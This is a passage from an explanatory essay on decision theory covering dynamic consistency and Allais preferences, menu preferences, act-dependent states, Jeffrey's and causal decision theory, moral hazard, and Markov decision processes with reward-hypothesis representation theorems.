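Each premise is a stronger assumption than it looks. Because the rule must always name an acceptable option, it yields a complete ordering even for an agent who cannot compare two options and just picks one. A commenter on a recent summary of the theorem made this point, objecting that the theorem shows only how we can describe behaviour, not whether people ought to have complete preferences.

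Hammond considers consistency almost a tautology. Once the agent reaches a choice point, only the rest of the tree is left, so an earlier recommendation to do something else no longer applies. If the agent remembers making a resolution and thinks it matters, he counts keeping it as part of the outcome.

He handles every other objection to consequentialism in the same way, by including whatever matters in the outcomes. He accepts that doing this without limit makes the doctrine a tautology, and says it has meaning only once we settle what counts as an outcome. But detailed outcomes also make the first premise harder to accept, because the rule must then cover decision trees that make no sense, much as Savage's theory requires preferences over impossible acts.

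### The Allais choices in two trees

The argument would rule out the choices that Allais described. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets and learns whether it is among the first 34 before learning its number. If it is, they choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 of those 34 tickets and nothing on the other. Two decision trees contain this choice and differ only in what the remaining 66 tickets pay.

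| | Tickets 35–100 | Tickets 1–34 | Plan that people with Allais preferences like best at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | $2,400 | $2,400 for certain, or the gamble | Take the certain $2,400 |
| Tree B | Nothing | $2,400 for certain, or the gamble | Take the gamble |

At the start, each tree is equivalent to one of the two choices in Allais's example, so these people prefer a different plan in each tree.

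But when they reach the choice, it is the same in both trees. If they take the certain $2,400 both times, they abandon their plan in tree B, and if they gamble both times, they abandon their plan in tree A. They therefore lack *dynamic consistency*, which means sticking at every later point to the plan they judged best at the start.

This can cost them money. Suppose a sophisticated person in tree B foresees that they will take the certain $2,400. At the start they prefer the gamble, so they would pay a dollar to have someone bind them to it. They end up a dollar worse off on every ticket than if they had carried out the plan without being bound. They might also pay to choose before learning whether the ticket is among the first 34, which means paying to avoid free information. Buchak defends such payments on the grounds that having better evidence is different from choosing well by one's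 own standards.

An expected utility maximiser avoids all this. If the certain $2,400 has a higher expected utility than the gamble at the later choice, its advantage at the start is 0.34 times as large, whatever the other 66 tickets pay.

### Replies to Hammond

What happened to the person in tree B depended on their making the same later choice in both trees. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, denied that they should. *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) explains his proposal: the agent looks back at the whole tree and treats each option as the lottery it would complete. In tree B, taking the certain $2,400 completes a 34% chance of $2,400, and gambling completes a 33% chance of $2,500. The person preferred the second lottery at the start and still does, so they gamble. In tree A they take the certain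 money. They carry out their plans in both trees, so nobody can charge them for binding themselves.

Machina thus gives up Hammond's premise of consistency, the principle that a choice should not depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. Cubitt and his co-authors call this principle *separability*. It would make the mother in Machina's other story toss her coin again and again. His view is easier to accept in her case, because we can say what the first toss achieved. In tree B, the only thing that distinguishes the person's situation is that they could have lost earlier. It is also unclear how far back they should look, since anyone who crossed a road that morning has also survived a risk.

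The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which leads to the same behaviour in these trees, but McClennen's agent follows the plan because it adopted the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as puzzling, because choosing against one's preferences seems to conflict with what a preference is. If the agent cares about honouring commitments, the description of the outcomes should include this, and the agent's preferences when it chooses should then reflect it. If the agent can't choose otherwise, the later "choice point" isn't really a choice. I think that people do sometimes treat a decision as settled, but that this answers Hammond only if they have a reason to do so when reconsidering would favour another option.

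The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld accepts that sequences of choices can test a theory but thinks Hammond used the wrong test. His own test concerns later choice points where the agent is indifferent between the best options. Theories that give up independence but keep a complete ordering fail this test, but theories that give up the ordering pass. He therefore uses decision trees to defend independence and attack completeness. McClennen and Hammond have disputed this.

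Brian Weatherson argues for expected utility from a narrower principle, which he applies to problems where the agent faces only one real choice. Under this *single choice principle*, if it is rational to decide in advance to do X on reaching a certain point, then doing X must be rational once the agent gets there. He argues that the principle rules out the extra weight that Buchak's theory gives to bad results. A defender of Machina can reply that the plan is about a whole gamble, while the later choice is only about what remains of it. Weatherson grants that someone can break the principle without being certain to lose money.

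According to one recent attempt to map the consistent combinations of views, we cannot judge a way of scoring gambles by itself. We also need to know how the agent works out which gamble each act amounts to, and how its earlier and later choices fit together. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has shown that an agent with Allais preferences that considers each choice afresh can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off whatever happens. An agent with the same preferences avoids this loss if it compares complete plans at the start, never picks a plan that is worse in every state than another, and carries out the plan it picks. But it must foresee every offer, and it may later have to act against what it would choose at that point. Hammond's argument is therefore strong against combining Allais preferences with considering each choice afresh, but much weaker against Allais preferences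 themselves.

### Do people carry out their plans?

Experiments can show which of these principles people follow. Cubitt and his colleagues gave each of 377 people in Nottingham one decision for real money, between a certain £8 and an 80% chance of £14. One group chose straight away. A second group first faced a risk that left them a 25% chance of reaching the choice, and a third faced six smaller risks that together left the same chance.

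| Group | Reached the choice | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier risk | 48 of 48 | 56% |
| One earlier risk | 50 of 162 | 48% |
| Six earlier risks | 46 of 167 | 52% |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance. Yet most of these people had preferences like those Allais described. In hypothetical questions, 54% preferred a 75% chance of £30 to a certain £18, but 88% preferred a 15% chance of £30 to a 20% chance of £18. If they had looked back at the whole tree as Machina proposed, far more than half should have gambled after surviving a risk. Only 4 of the 144 people who made a choice mentioned the past when explaining it. With groups of about fifty, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but not one as large as we would expect from the hypothetical answers.

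If people ignore the past and also have Allais preferences, they must break some other principle. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four principles with real payments and found that people violated *timing independence*, which requires them to choose the same option before a chance event as they would after it. So people's plans differ from their later choices, like those of the person in tree B.

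The psychologists Rachel Barkan and Jerome Busemeyer observed such changes directly. They asked people to plan whether they would take a second gamble after winning or losing a first, and then to decide again once they knew the result. Some people changed their minds, and they tended to become more cautious after a win and bolder after a loss. This suggests that experiencing a result affects people in ways they do not foresee, even when it teaches them nothing new. *When Allais meets Ulysses* reports a later experiment in which the same people faced several versions of a problem. The size of the probabilities also mattered, particularly for whether people treated a lottery in stages like the equivalent lottery in one step.

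People may also dislike planning itself. In *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, Hey and Paradiso (1999) auctioned 40 students in York the right to play three versions of the same problem. In the sequential version, players chose after some of the uncertainty had been settled. In the planned version, they committed to a choice beforehand. In the one-step version, they chose between two lotteries at the start. Each version offered the same chances of winning.

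| Lotteries available | Mean bid, sequential | Mean bid, planned | Mean bid, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of £4, or 24% chance of £12 | £4.51 | £2.42 | £3.92 |
| 60% chance of £4, or 48% chance of £7 | £3.30 | £1.93 | £3.24 |
| 30% chance of £4, or 6% chance of £40 | £7.77 | £4.06 | £6.99 |

The students bid much less for the planned version every time. A wish to keep their options open cannot fully explain this, because the one-step version also required an immediate choice and they bid nearly as much for it as for the sequential one. They also bid nearly £8 for the last problem, although its better lottery paid £2.40 on average, so the amounts are suspect. The experiment is better evidence that presentation matters than of how much people would pay to avoid planning.

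### Preferences over menus

People may care about when they choose or what else they could have chosen. A list of plans and final payments leaves these preferences out. Economists represent some of them as preferences over *menus*, which are sets of options that an agent will choose from later. In the basic model, a menu is as good as its best item, so adding a worse item makes no difference.

David Kreps dropped this assumption in 1979 to represent a desire for flexibility. Suppose a diner must book a restaurant today and does not know whether they will be in the mood for steak or fish. Steak is worth 6 to them in a steak mood and 1 in a fish mood, while fish is worth 2 and 4, with the probabilities of the moods already included in these numbers. A restaurant that serves only steak is worth 6 + 1 = 7, one that serves only fish is worth 2 + 4 = 6, and one that serves both is worth 6 + 4 =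 10. In symbols, the value of a menu M is

V(M) = Σ max u(x, s),

where the sum runs over the moods s and each maximum over the items x in M. Kreps proved that preferences over menus have this form if they meet two conditions besides being an ordering. The agent never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it, and if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu brings none either. What this adds to Savage is that the states need not be given in advance. An observer can infer from someone's choice of restaurant that they expect their tastes to vary, although more than one set of moods may fit the same choices.

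A year earlier, Kreps and Evan Porteus had studied preferences about when uncertainty is resolved. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent receives 100 or nothing next year, and the agent can learn the result today or next year but can't act on it either way. The basic model treats the two cases as the same lottery. Kreps and Porteus let the agent apply a further function φ to the amount it expects, given what it knows by the end of today. Learning today is then worth 0.5 × φ(100) + 0.5 × φ(0), and learning next year is worth φ(50). If φ(x) = x², these come to 5,000 and 2,500, so the agent prefers to learn today. If φ(x) = √x, they come to 5 and about 7.1, so it prefers to wait. The agent still satisfies independence at each date, but it can prefer one lottery to another even when both give the same final chances.

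Economists use models derived from this one to study savings and share prices. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) report that the agents in one well-known model of this kind would give up 31% of their lifetime consumption to have all uncertainty resolved early. They call this figure debatable, and report 17% from simulations of another economy. Nobody had comparable measurements from real people, so they designed a laboratory experiment to elicit them.

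Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer represented temptation in 2001 by letting an agent prefer a *smaller* menu. Each item x has a utility u(x), which measures how good it is for the agent, and a temptation value v(x). The value of a menu M is

V(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x),

where both maxima run over the items in M. Suppose salad has u = 10 and v = 0, while a burger has u = 4 and v = 5. A menu with only salad is worth 10, and one with only a burger is worth 4 + 5 − 5 = 4. A menu with both is worth 10 − 5 = 5. The diner still orders salad, since 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 5, but resisting the burger costs 5. If the burger's temptation value were 8, the diner would order it, and the menu would be worth 12 − 8 = 4.

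On this account, Ulysses can ask for the ropes without changing his mind. He has one stable ranking of menus, in which going home with no alternative comes above having to resist the sirens. In this theory, unlike the basic model, an option can matter even if the agent never takes it.

Each theory of menus rules out the behaviour that the other was designed to explain. Kreps's agent never prefers fewer options. The diner with uncertain moods values a combined menu above both of the menus that make it up, which Gul and Pesendorfer's agent never does. Real people probably want both commitment and flexibility. Someone who isn't sure what they will want next month has a good reason not to commit now, which may partly explain why economists have found less demand for commitment than they expected.

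## Acts that change how likely the states are

When the grower was deciding whether to run a trial, the chance that the soil suited the crop was 0.5 under every plan. That decision satisfied *act-state independence*, the assumption that the agent's choice does not change the probabilities of the states of nature. Many ordinary decisions violate it. Suppose irrigating a field costs 10 and raises the chance of a good harvest, worth 100, from 0.4 to 0.7. A good harvest and a bad harvest seem to be the natural choice of states.

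| Act | Good harvest | Bad harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigate | 90 | −10 |
| Do not irrigate | 100 | 0 |

Not irrigating is better by 10 in each state. Savage's formula gives each state a single probability, so it puts not irrigating ahead by 10 whatever that probability is. But irrigating raises the probability of the better state from 0.4 to 0.7, so irrigating is worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × (−10) = 60, while not irrigating is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who makes the same mistake before an exam. He doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he will pass or fail, forgetting that studying makes him more likely to pass.

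The sure-thing principle also fails in such cases. Suppose the water is free whenever the harvest is bad, so that both acts then pay 0. Irrigating is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63 and not irrigating is worth 40, so the grower irrigates. Now suppose an insurer pays 200 for a bad harvest, whatever the grower did. Irrigating is worth 63 + 0.3 × 200 = 123 and not irrigating is worth 40 + 0.6 × 200 = 160, so the grower does not irrigate. According to the sure-thing principle, the insurance should make no difference, because with or without it the two acts pay the same as each other in a bad harvest. But the grower's switch is sensible, because a bad harvest now pays the most and irrigating makes it less likely.

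The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form of this reversal and concludes that the principle is reasonable only when the states are independent of the acts. Savage's businessman could ignore the election because buying a property would not affect who won.

### States as responses

We can keep Savage's theory if we choose different states. Savage considered a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelet. He said that there are then four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition (good or rotten) and the effect a rotten egg would have (spoiling the omelet or not). He thought that this solution would always work. For the grower, each state can specify how the field would respond to each act. If irrigation never ruins a harvest, there are three of these *response states*.

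| Act | Good either way (0.4) | Good only if irrigated (0.3) | Bad either way (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigate | 90 | 90 | −10 | 60 |
| Do not irrigate | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The grower's choice doesn't affect which response state is true, and the expected utilities are correct. Not irrigating is also no longer better in every state. A smoker deciding whether to quit can likewise replace states that specify how long they will live with states that specify how their body would react to smoking.

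The grower doesn't need to know the exact probabilities of the response states. Irrigation might also ruin some harvests. If the probability that the field does well only without irrigation is 0.1, the probabilities in the table become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and the two acts are still worth 60 and 40.

But the number of response states grows quickly. If each of ten acts has five possible results, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, response states. Even with only five outcomes, Savage's theorem then requires the agent to rank a number of acts that is about 6.8 million digits long.

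A causal model can be much shorter. *Subjective Causality* (2024) represents an agent's preferences with a set of causal equations, a probability function over the outside factors in the equations, and a utility function. For example, the harvest might be good if it rains, or if the grower irrigates and the well does not run dry. If rain has probability 0.4, and a rainless year with enough water in the well has probability 0.3, this one rule produces all three response states. Each action, combined with the equations, yields an act in Savage's sense.

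Response states are also hard to observe. A grower who irrigates and has a good harvest never learns whether it would have been good anyway. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, calls such states "lists of counterfactuals" and compares the difficulty to that of a patient who has surgery at one hospital and can't find out how the same operation would have gone at another. This is a problem for Savage's method of measuring beliefs, because nobody can settle a bet on whether a harvest was good *only* because of irrigation.

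Karni accepts response states anyway, and uses them to rework Savage's omelet example. Savage's table distinguishes throwing away a good egg from throwing away a rotten one. Karni treats these as one outcome, because a cook who throws the egg away without looking will never know which it was. He also adds states in which the egg would appear rotten if broken into the bowl but good if broken into a saucer, or the reverse. Savage left these states out because he assumed that inspection is always accurate, whereas Karni lets the cook judge whether it is.

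### Choosing states without knowing beliefs

To apply Savage's theory, a theorist must choose states that the agent does not think it can influence. This requires knowing some of the agent's beliefs, but Savage meant to infer those beliefs from the agent's preferences. If a grower thinks that singing to seedlings helps them grow, "a good harvest" is an unsuitable state for the grower's decision whether to sing, but it is suitable for a neighbour who thinks singing is useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this circularity as more serious than the difficulty of finding independent states.

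This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to define belief in terms of preference, but less to someone who only wants help with a decision, since the grower presumably knows whether they believe singing works.

The definitions can also be circular. If a state is a function from acts to outcomes, an act cannot also be just a function from states to outcomes. *Objects of revealed preference*, a philosophical blog post, suggests using two descriptions of each act. Suppose someone reaches for an apple that may be made of wax. Describing the act as "taking an apple" would rule out the possibility that it is wax, so we first describe it as "taking the thing that looks like an apple" and use that description to set up the states. We then represent the act as a function that yields an apple in one state and a lump of wax in the other. According to the post, this doesn't always work, because someone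 who suspects that their arms have just become paralysed can't be sure of taking anything.

In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) identify actions with descriptions in a simple language and construct the states and outcomes while proving a representation theorem. This removes the need to choose states in advance, but someone still has to choose the language.

### Jeffrey's theory

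Jeffrey's theory, in which agents rank propositions, does not need independent states at all. The desirability of a proposition p is

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p),

where the pᵢ are separate ways for p to be true that together cover every possibility, and P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given that p is true. "The grower irrigates" can be true with a good harvest or with a bad one, so its desirability is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × (−10) = 60. The desirability of not irrigating is 40. The grower can use the original description of the problem, with good and bad harvests, and get the right answer.

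The equation also applies to propositions that are not acts. Suppose the grower thinks the probability that they will irrigate is 0.5. A good harvest with irrigation then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and a good harvest without it has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The desirability of a good harvest is (0.35 × 90 + 0.2 × 100) / 0.55, or about 93.6. This calculation needs a probability for the grower's own act. Some philosophers doubt that people can have such probabilities while they are still deciding, but Elliott argues in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that they can.

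The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for the theory in the 1960s. It assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that any proposition can be divided into more specific ones, for example by adding how a coin would land. It also assumes two conditions called *averaging* and *impartiality*. Averaging says that if two propositions can't both be true, the desirability of "one or the other" is never higher than both of theirs or lower than both. In the example, a good harvest is worth 93.6, between 90 and 100. Impartiality concerns a test of whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable. The test combines each of them with the same better or worse alternative and checks whether the results are equally desirable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same answer for every such alternative. Jeffrey said of this condition,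 "The axiom is there because we need it".

Bolker's theorem guarantees that at least one pair of probability and desirability functions fits the agent's preferences, but usually many pairs do. The two pairs below both fit the same grower's preferences.

| Case | Probability, first pair | Desirability, first pair | Probability, second pair | Desirability, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigate, good harvest | 0.35 | 90 | 0.49 | 64.3 |
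| Irrigate, bad harvest | 0.15 | −10 | 0.06 | −25 |
| Do not irrigate, good harvest | 0.20 | 100 | 0.30 | 66.7 |
| Do not irrigate, bad harvest | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

To get the second pair, we multiply each case's probability by 0.5 + d/100, where d is the case's desirability, and divide d by the same number. Irrigating is now worth about 54.5 and not irrigating about 44.4, and the ranking of all propositions built from the four cases stays the same. But an unirrigated field is more likely to do badly under the first pair and more likely to do well under the second. Someone who knows only the grower's preferences can't tell whether the grower thinks irrigation raises the chance of a good harvest from 0.4 to 0.7 or from 0.67 to 0.89.

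The probability function is unique only if desirability has no upper or lower limit. The philosopher James Joyce does not see this as a defect, because he thinks reasonable conditions on preferences should not be enough to determine someone's beliefs. Anyone who wants a unique function can add conditions on which propositions the agent finds more probable. Richard Bradley showed that letting the agent rank "if" statements also gives a unique function.

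Savage's own uniqueness result is weaker than it looks because it depends on a convention that the utility of an outcome is the same in every state, as Karni (2007) points out in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*. In the planting example, we can raise the probability of suitable soil from 1/2 to 2/3 if we halve the utility of everything that happens on suitable soil. Planting is then worth 2/3 × 50 − 1/3 × 60, or about 13.3, instead of 20. The value of every other act shrinks in the same proportion, so the grower's preferences stay the same. Savage's axioms allow both sets of probabilities and utilities, and no choice among acts can show which is correct. Jeffrey's theory therefore gives up less, compared with Savage's, than it first seems to.

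The theory lets agents describe a problem as they see it, without having to find states that are independent of their acts. But they still need some causal judgement. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1990) observes that someone applying the theory has to pick out the propositions that the agent can make true at will, and that the preference ranking does not identify them.

### Causes and signs

Causal decision theorists think conditional probability is the wrong measure of an act's influence, because it also reflects what the act is merely a sign of. Suppose irrigated fields do better only because growers with rich soil tend to irrigate. For a grower who doesn't know how rich their soil is, the probability of a good harvest given irrigation may be high even though the water does nothing. *Evidential decision theory* uses conditional probabilities, as Jeffrey's equation does, so it can overrate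 irrigation, whereas *causal decision theory* counts only the difference irrigation would make.

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the prediction is right 99% of the time, the expected value conditional on each choice is $990,000 for the closed box alone and $11,000 for both. Causal decision theorists still take both, because the money is already in place and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. The student used the same reasoning about the exam. Causal decision theorists accept it here because the choice can't affect the prediction, whereas studying does affect the exam result. Their opponents reply that people who take one box end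 up richer, and causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrational people.

To measure an act's influence, Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, use the probability of a counterfactual such as "if I irrigated, the harvest would be good". In the table of response states, this probability is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Shaffer (2008), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, objects that there is no known coherent way to assign probabilities to counterfactuals, and concludes that neither evidential nor causal decision theory is an adequate model of planning.

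The philosopher David Lewis avoided these statements by putting the causal facts into the states. His formula is

EU(A) = Σ P(K) · u(K & A),

where each K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts. These are response states under another name, so the grower who used the table to get 60 and 40 has already followed causal decision theory. Lewis's theory also has the costs of response states, since the agent needs a probability for each K.

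Someone can assign beliefs and values to propositions, as Jeffrey does, and still choose by a causal rule. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* separates the framework that describes beliefs and values from the rule for choosing, and Joyce proved a representation theorem that covers both evidential and causal decision theory.

### Economists and moral hazard

Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. If an insurer offers to pay too much for a house destroyed by fire, the owner may become careless or even burn it down. The insurer can't treat the chance of a fire as fixed, because its offer affects what the owner does.

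The economist Jacques Drèze modelled an agent who chooses a bet and also takes an action, unseen by others, that influences the result. If each available action produces a probability function π, and Π is the set of these functions, the value of a bet f is

V(f) = max Σ π(s) · u(f(s)),

where the maximum runs over the functions in Π. The agent always takes the action that is best for the bet it holds. A survey by Drèze and Rustichini proves a representation theorem for such agents. Suppose the grower can irrigate in secret and the water costs nothing. A bet that pays 100 for a good harvest is worth 70, because the grower will irrigate. A bet that pays 100 for a bad harvest is worth 60, because the grower won't. An observer who took these values as the grower's probabilities would get 0.7 for a good harvest and 0.6 for a bad one, which add up to 1.3.

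Many decision theorists say that Savage's framework can't be used when agents influence the states. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, argues that this goes too far if the aim is only to describe what people do. He shows that Drèze's agents obey a definite set of axioms about bets, although they violate the sure-thing principle. His example is a manager who decides whether her employee will be promoted and also bets on the outcome. An observer who sees only her bets can't distinguish her from someone who has no influence, is unsure of the probabilities and always assumes the most favourable ones.

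Karni's models let the observer see the actions as well. The agent chooses a pair, such as a diet and a health insurance policy, and each action has its own probabilities for the possible effects. Karni (2005), in *Subjective Expected Utility Theory without States of the World*, develops a theory of this kind that has no states of nature. In the 2007 version, the value of action a with bet b is

V(a, b) = fₐ(Σ π(θ; a) · u(b(θ); θ)),

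where θ ranges over the effects and fₐ adjusts for what the agent likes or dislikes about the action itself. For the grower, θ is the harvest and π(good; irrigate) is 0.7. If irrigating subtracts 10, then irrigating with a bet that pays 100 for a good harvest is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, as before.

These probabilities still depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Karni shows that they become unique if the agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, and we know its preferences after a sufficiently varied range of evidence. Uniqueness matters in practice, he argues, because an employer who knows a worker's preferences but attributes the wrong probabilities to the worker can offer a contract that fails to motivate them. But as Baccelli observes, Karni's method requires someone to observe the agent's actions, which economists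 who study moral hazard usually assume is impossible or too costly.

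## Repeated feedback between agent and environment

Irrigating a field affects one harvest, but in other cases each choice changes the circumstances in which the agent makes the next one. Suppose a grower decides every year whether to crop a field or rest it.

| Soil this year | Act | Earnings | Soil next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Crop | 10 | Poor |
| Rich | Rest | 0 | Rich |
| Poor | Crop | 4 | Poor |
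| Poor | Rest | 0 | Rich |

A *Markov decision process* is a model in which each act yields a reward and moves the world to a new state. The new state, or its probability if chance is involved, depends only on the current state and the act. A "state" here is the condition of the world at one moment. It differs from Savage's states of nature because the agent partly controls it through its acts. The mathematician Richard Bellman studied such processes in 1957 in connection with the replacement of equipment (Pitis, 2019, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*). They are now the usual model in *reinforcement learning*, the branch of computer science that studies agents learning from rewards by trial and error.

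The grower adds up the earnings of all future years but gives later years less weight. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, earnings next year count for 0.9 of their amount, earnings the year after for 0.81, and so on. Starting from rich soil, cropping every year is worth 10 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 + … = 46, while cropping and resting in alternate years is worth 10 + 0.81 × 10 + 0.81² × 10 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.81), or about 52.6. Starting from poor soil, the alternating grower rests first, so the plan is worth 0.9 × 52.6, or about 47.4.

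To find out whether any other plan is better, we only have to check what happens if the grower departs from the alternating plan once and then returns to it.

- On rich soil, resting instead of cropping gives 0 + 0.9 × 52.6 = 47.4, which is less than 52.6.
- On poor soil, cropping instead of resting gives 4 + 0.9 × 47.4 = 46.6, which is less than 47.4.

In these models, if no single departure from a plan helps in any state, no other plan does better, however complicated. So alternating is the best plan, even though cropping always pays more than resting in the current year. Resting poor soil is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above 2/3, so a sufficiently impatient grower would crop it instead.

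The general rule behind these checks is the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)].

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, r(s, a) is the reward for act a in that state, and γ is the discount factor. The maximum is taken over acts and the sum over next states. The equation takes the place of backward induction, because the problem has no last year to start from. The best plan needs only two instructions, one for each kind of soil.

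A Markov decision process can therefore represent feedback, but not if the grower's preferences are only about end states. Thirty years of resting a rich field and thirty years of alternating both end with rich soil, so the fifteen harvests from alternating would not affect which the grower prefers. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, prove that if an agent ignores the path, the utility of a history is φ(last state) − φ(first state), for some function φ. They suggest that this form of utility suits freestyle swimming but not figure skating, where the performance itself matters.

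### When rewards can stand in for preferences

The soil example starts with yearly rewards. If we start instead with someone's preferences over histories, we need to know whether rewards exist that represent them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that they always do. His *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

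This is easy to show if the reward may depend on the whole past. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) imply that every history has a utility. The reward for each step can then be the amount that the step adds to the utility of the history so far. But to calculate this reward, an agent may have to remember the whole history. It is harder to show when a *Markov* reward exists, meaning one that depends only on the latest observation and act.

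The answer is that the preferences must satisfy one more axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a single step, such as cropping rich soil, and let A and B be any two histories that might follow it. Roughly, the axiom says that putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by a number γ(t), which depends on t but not on A or B. To state this without mentioning utilities, Bowling and his co-authors use lotteries. The agent must be indifferent between these two:

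- "t, then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise;
- "t, then B" with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

If γ(t) is 1, both lotteries are coin tosses, and the axiom implies that the agent is indifferent to whether t delays A or B.

The reward follows in a few lines. Give the empty history, in which nothing happens, a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. Now take A to be some history h and B to be the empty history. The two lotteries have equal expected utility, so multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

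u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

For example, resting poor soil and then cropping it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the grower. Cropping rich soil first and then doing this is worth 10 + 0.9 × 9 = 18.1. Conversely, any preferences that fit this equation and maximise expected utility satisfy all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

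Their theorem builds on earlier ones. In 2019, Pitis derived a similar equation and showed that a fixed discount factor cannot fit some reasonable preferences. In one example, someone walks along a cliff forever and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Pitis also assigns values to several walks that include a jump. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit those walks and the high path make the low path worth −30 instead of 100 and the middle path −20 instead of 0, which reverses their order. No other fixed discount factor below 1 works.

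Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh simplified the conditions by assuming that an agent comparing possible futures from the present state can ignore how it got there. Under this assumption, called *memorylessness*, each step has a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows. Memorylessness is equivalent to the axiom of Bowling and his co-authors if the axiom's multiplier, γ(t), can be any positive number, including one above 1. Preferences must meet a stronger condition, *additivity*, to be represented by a plain sum of rewards, in which every multiplier is 1.

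These theorems do not quite justify the usual model, a Markov decision process with a constant discount factor. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that all three let the discount factor vary from step to step.

Even where suitable rewards exist, it is easy to choose the wrong ones. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and tries to beat the previous day's time for motivation. If only daily improvement is rewarded, the runner does best by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again. Penalizing slower times as well fixes this. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best plan unchanged only if they are differences in some function of the state, much like the utilities of an agent who cares only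 about end states.

### A field cropped in exactly one of two years

Some simple preferences have no Markov reward. Suppose someone wants a field cropped in exactly one of the next two years and does not mind which. Suppose also that the field looks the same in the second year whatever happened in the first. (In the soil example it would not, because poor soil would show that the grower had cropped it.)

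Let c be the reward for cropping in the second year and r the reward for resting. If the grower crops in the first year, resting must be better in the second:

r(crop) + γ(crop) · r > r(crop) + γ(crop) · c, so r > c.

If the grower rests in the first year, cropping must be better in the second:

r(rest) + γ(rest) · c > r(rest) + γ(rest) · r, so c > r.

Resting would have to be worth both more and less than cropping. Both inequalities concern the second year, so neither changing the discount factors nor telling the grower the date removes the contradiction. These preferences violate temporal γ-indifference because the first year's act reverses the ranking of what might follow it. They are not irrational, since anyone who wants two people to take turns has a preference of the same kind.

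Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) discovered this type of failure in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In their example, an agent has two acts available and must take a different one in each of two states. Any reward that makes both acceptable plans optimal also makes it optimal to take the same act in both states. They also tested how common such failures are in small environments, typically with four states and three acts. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable plans and checked whether some reward would make exactly those plans optimal. In nearly every setting, no such reward existed for some of the sets. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none.

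### What the state has to remember

The landowner's problem is solved if the state includes a record of what the grower did in the first year. The reward can then be 0 in the first year and 1 in the second year if the grower does the opposite of what they did in the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four histories have the right values.

| First year | Second year | Reward in second year | Value at the start |
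|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | Rest | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rest | Crop | 1 | 0.9 |
| Crop | Crop | 0 | 0 |
| Rest | Rest | 0 | 0 |

This adds a single yes-or-no entry to the state, but other preferences can require many more distinctions. Thirty years of cropping or resting have 2³⁰ possible records, which is more than a billion. If the landowner's preferences depended on the exact order of the years in some irregular way, the state would have to distinguish all of these records.

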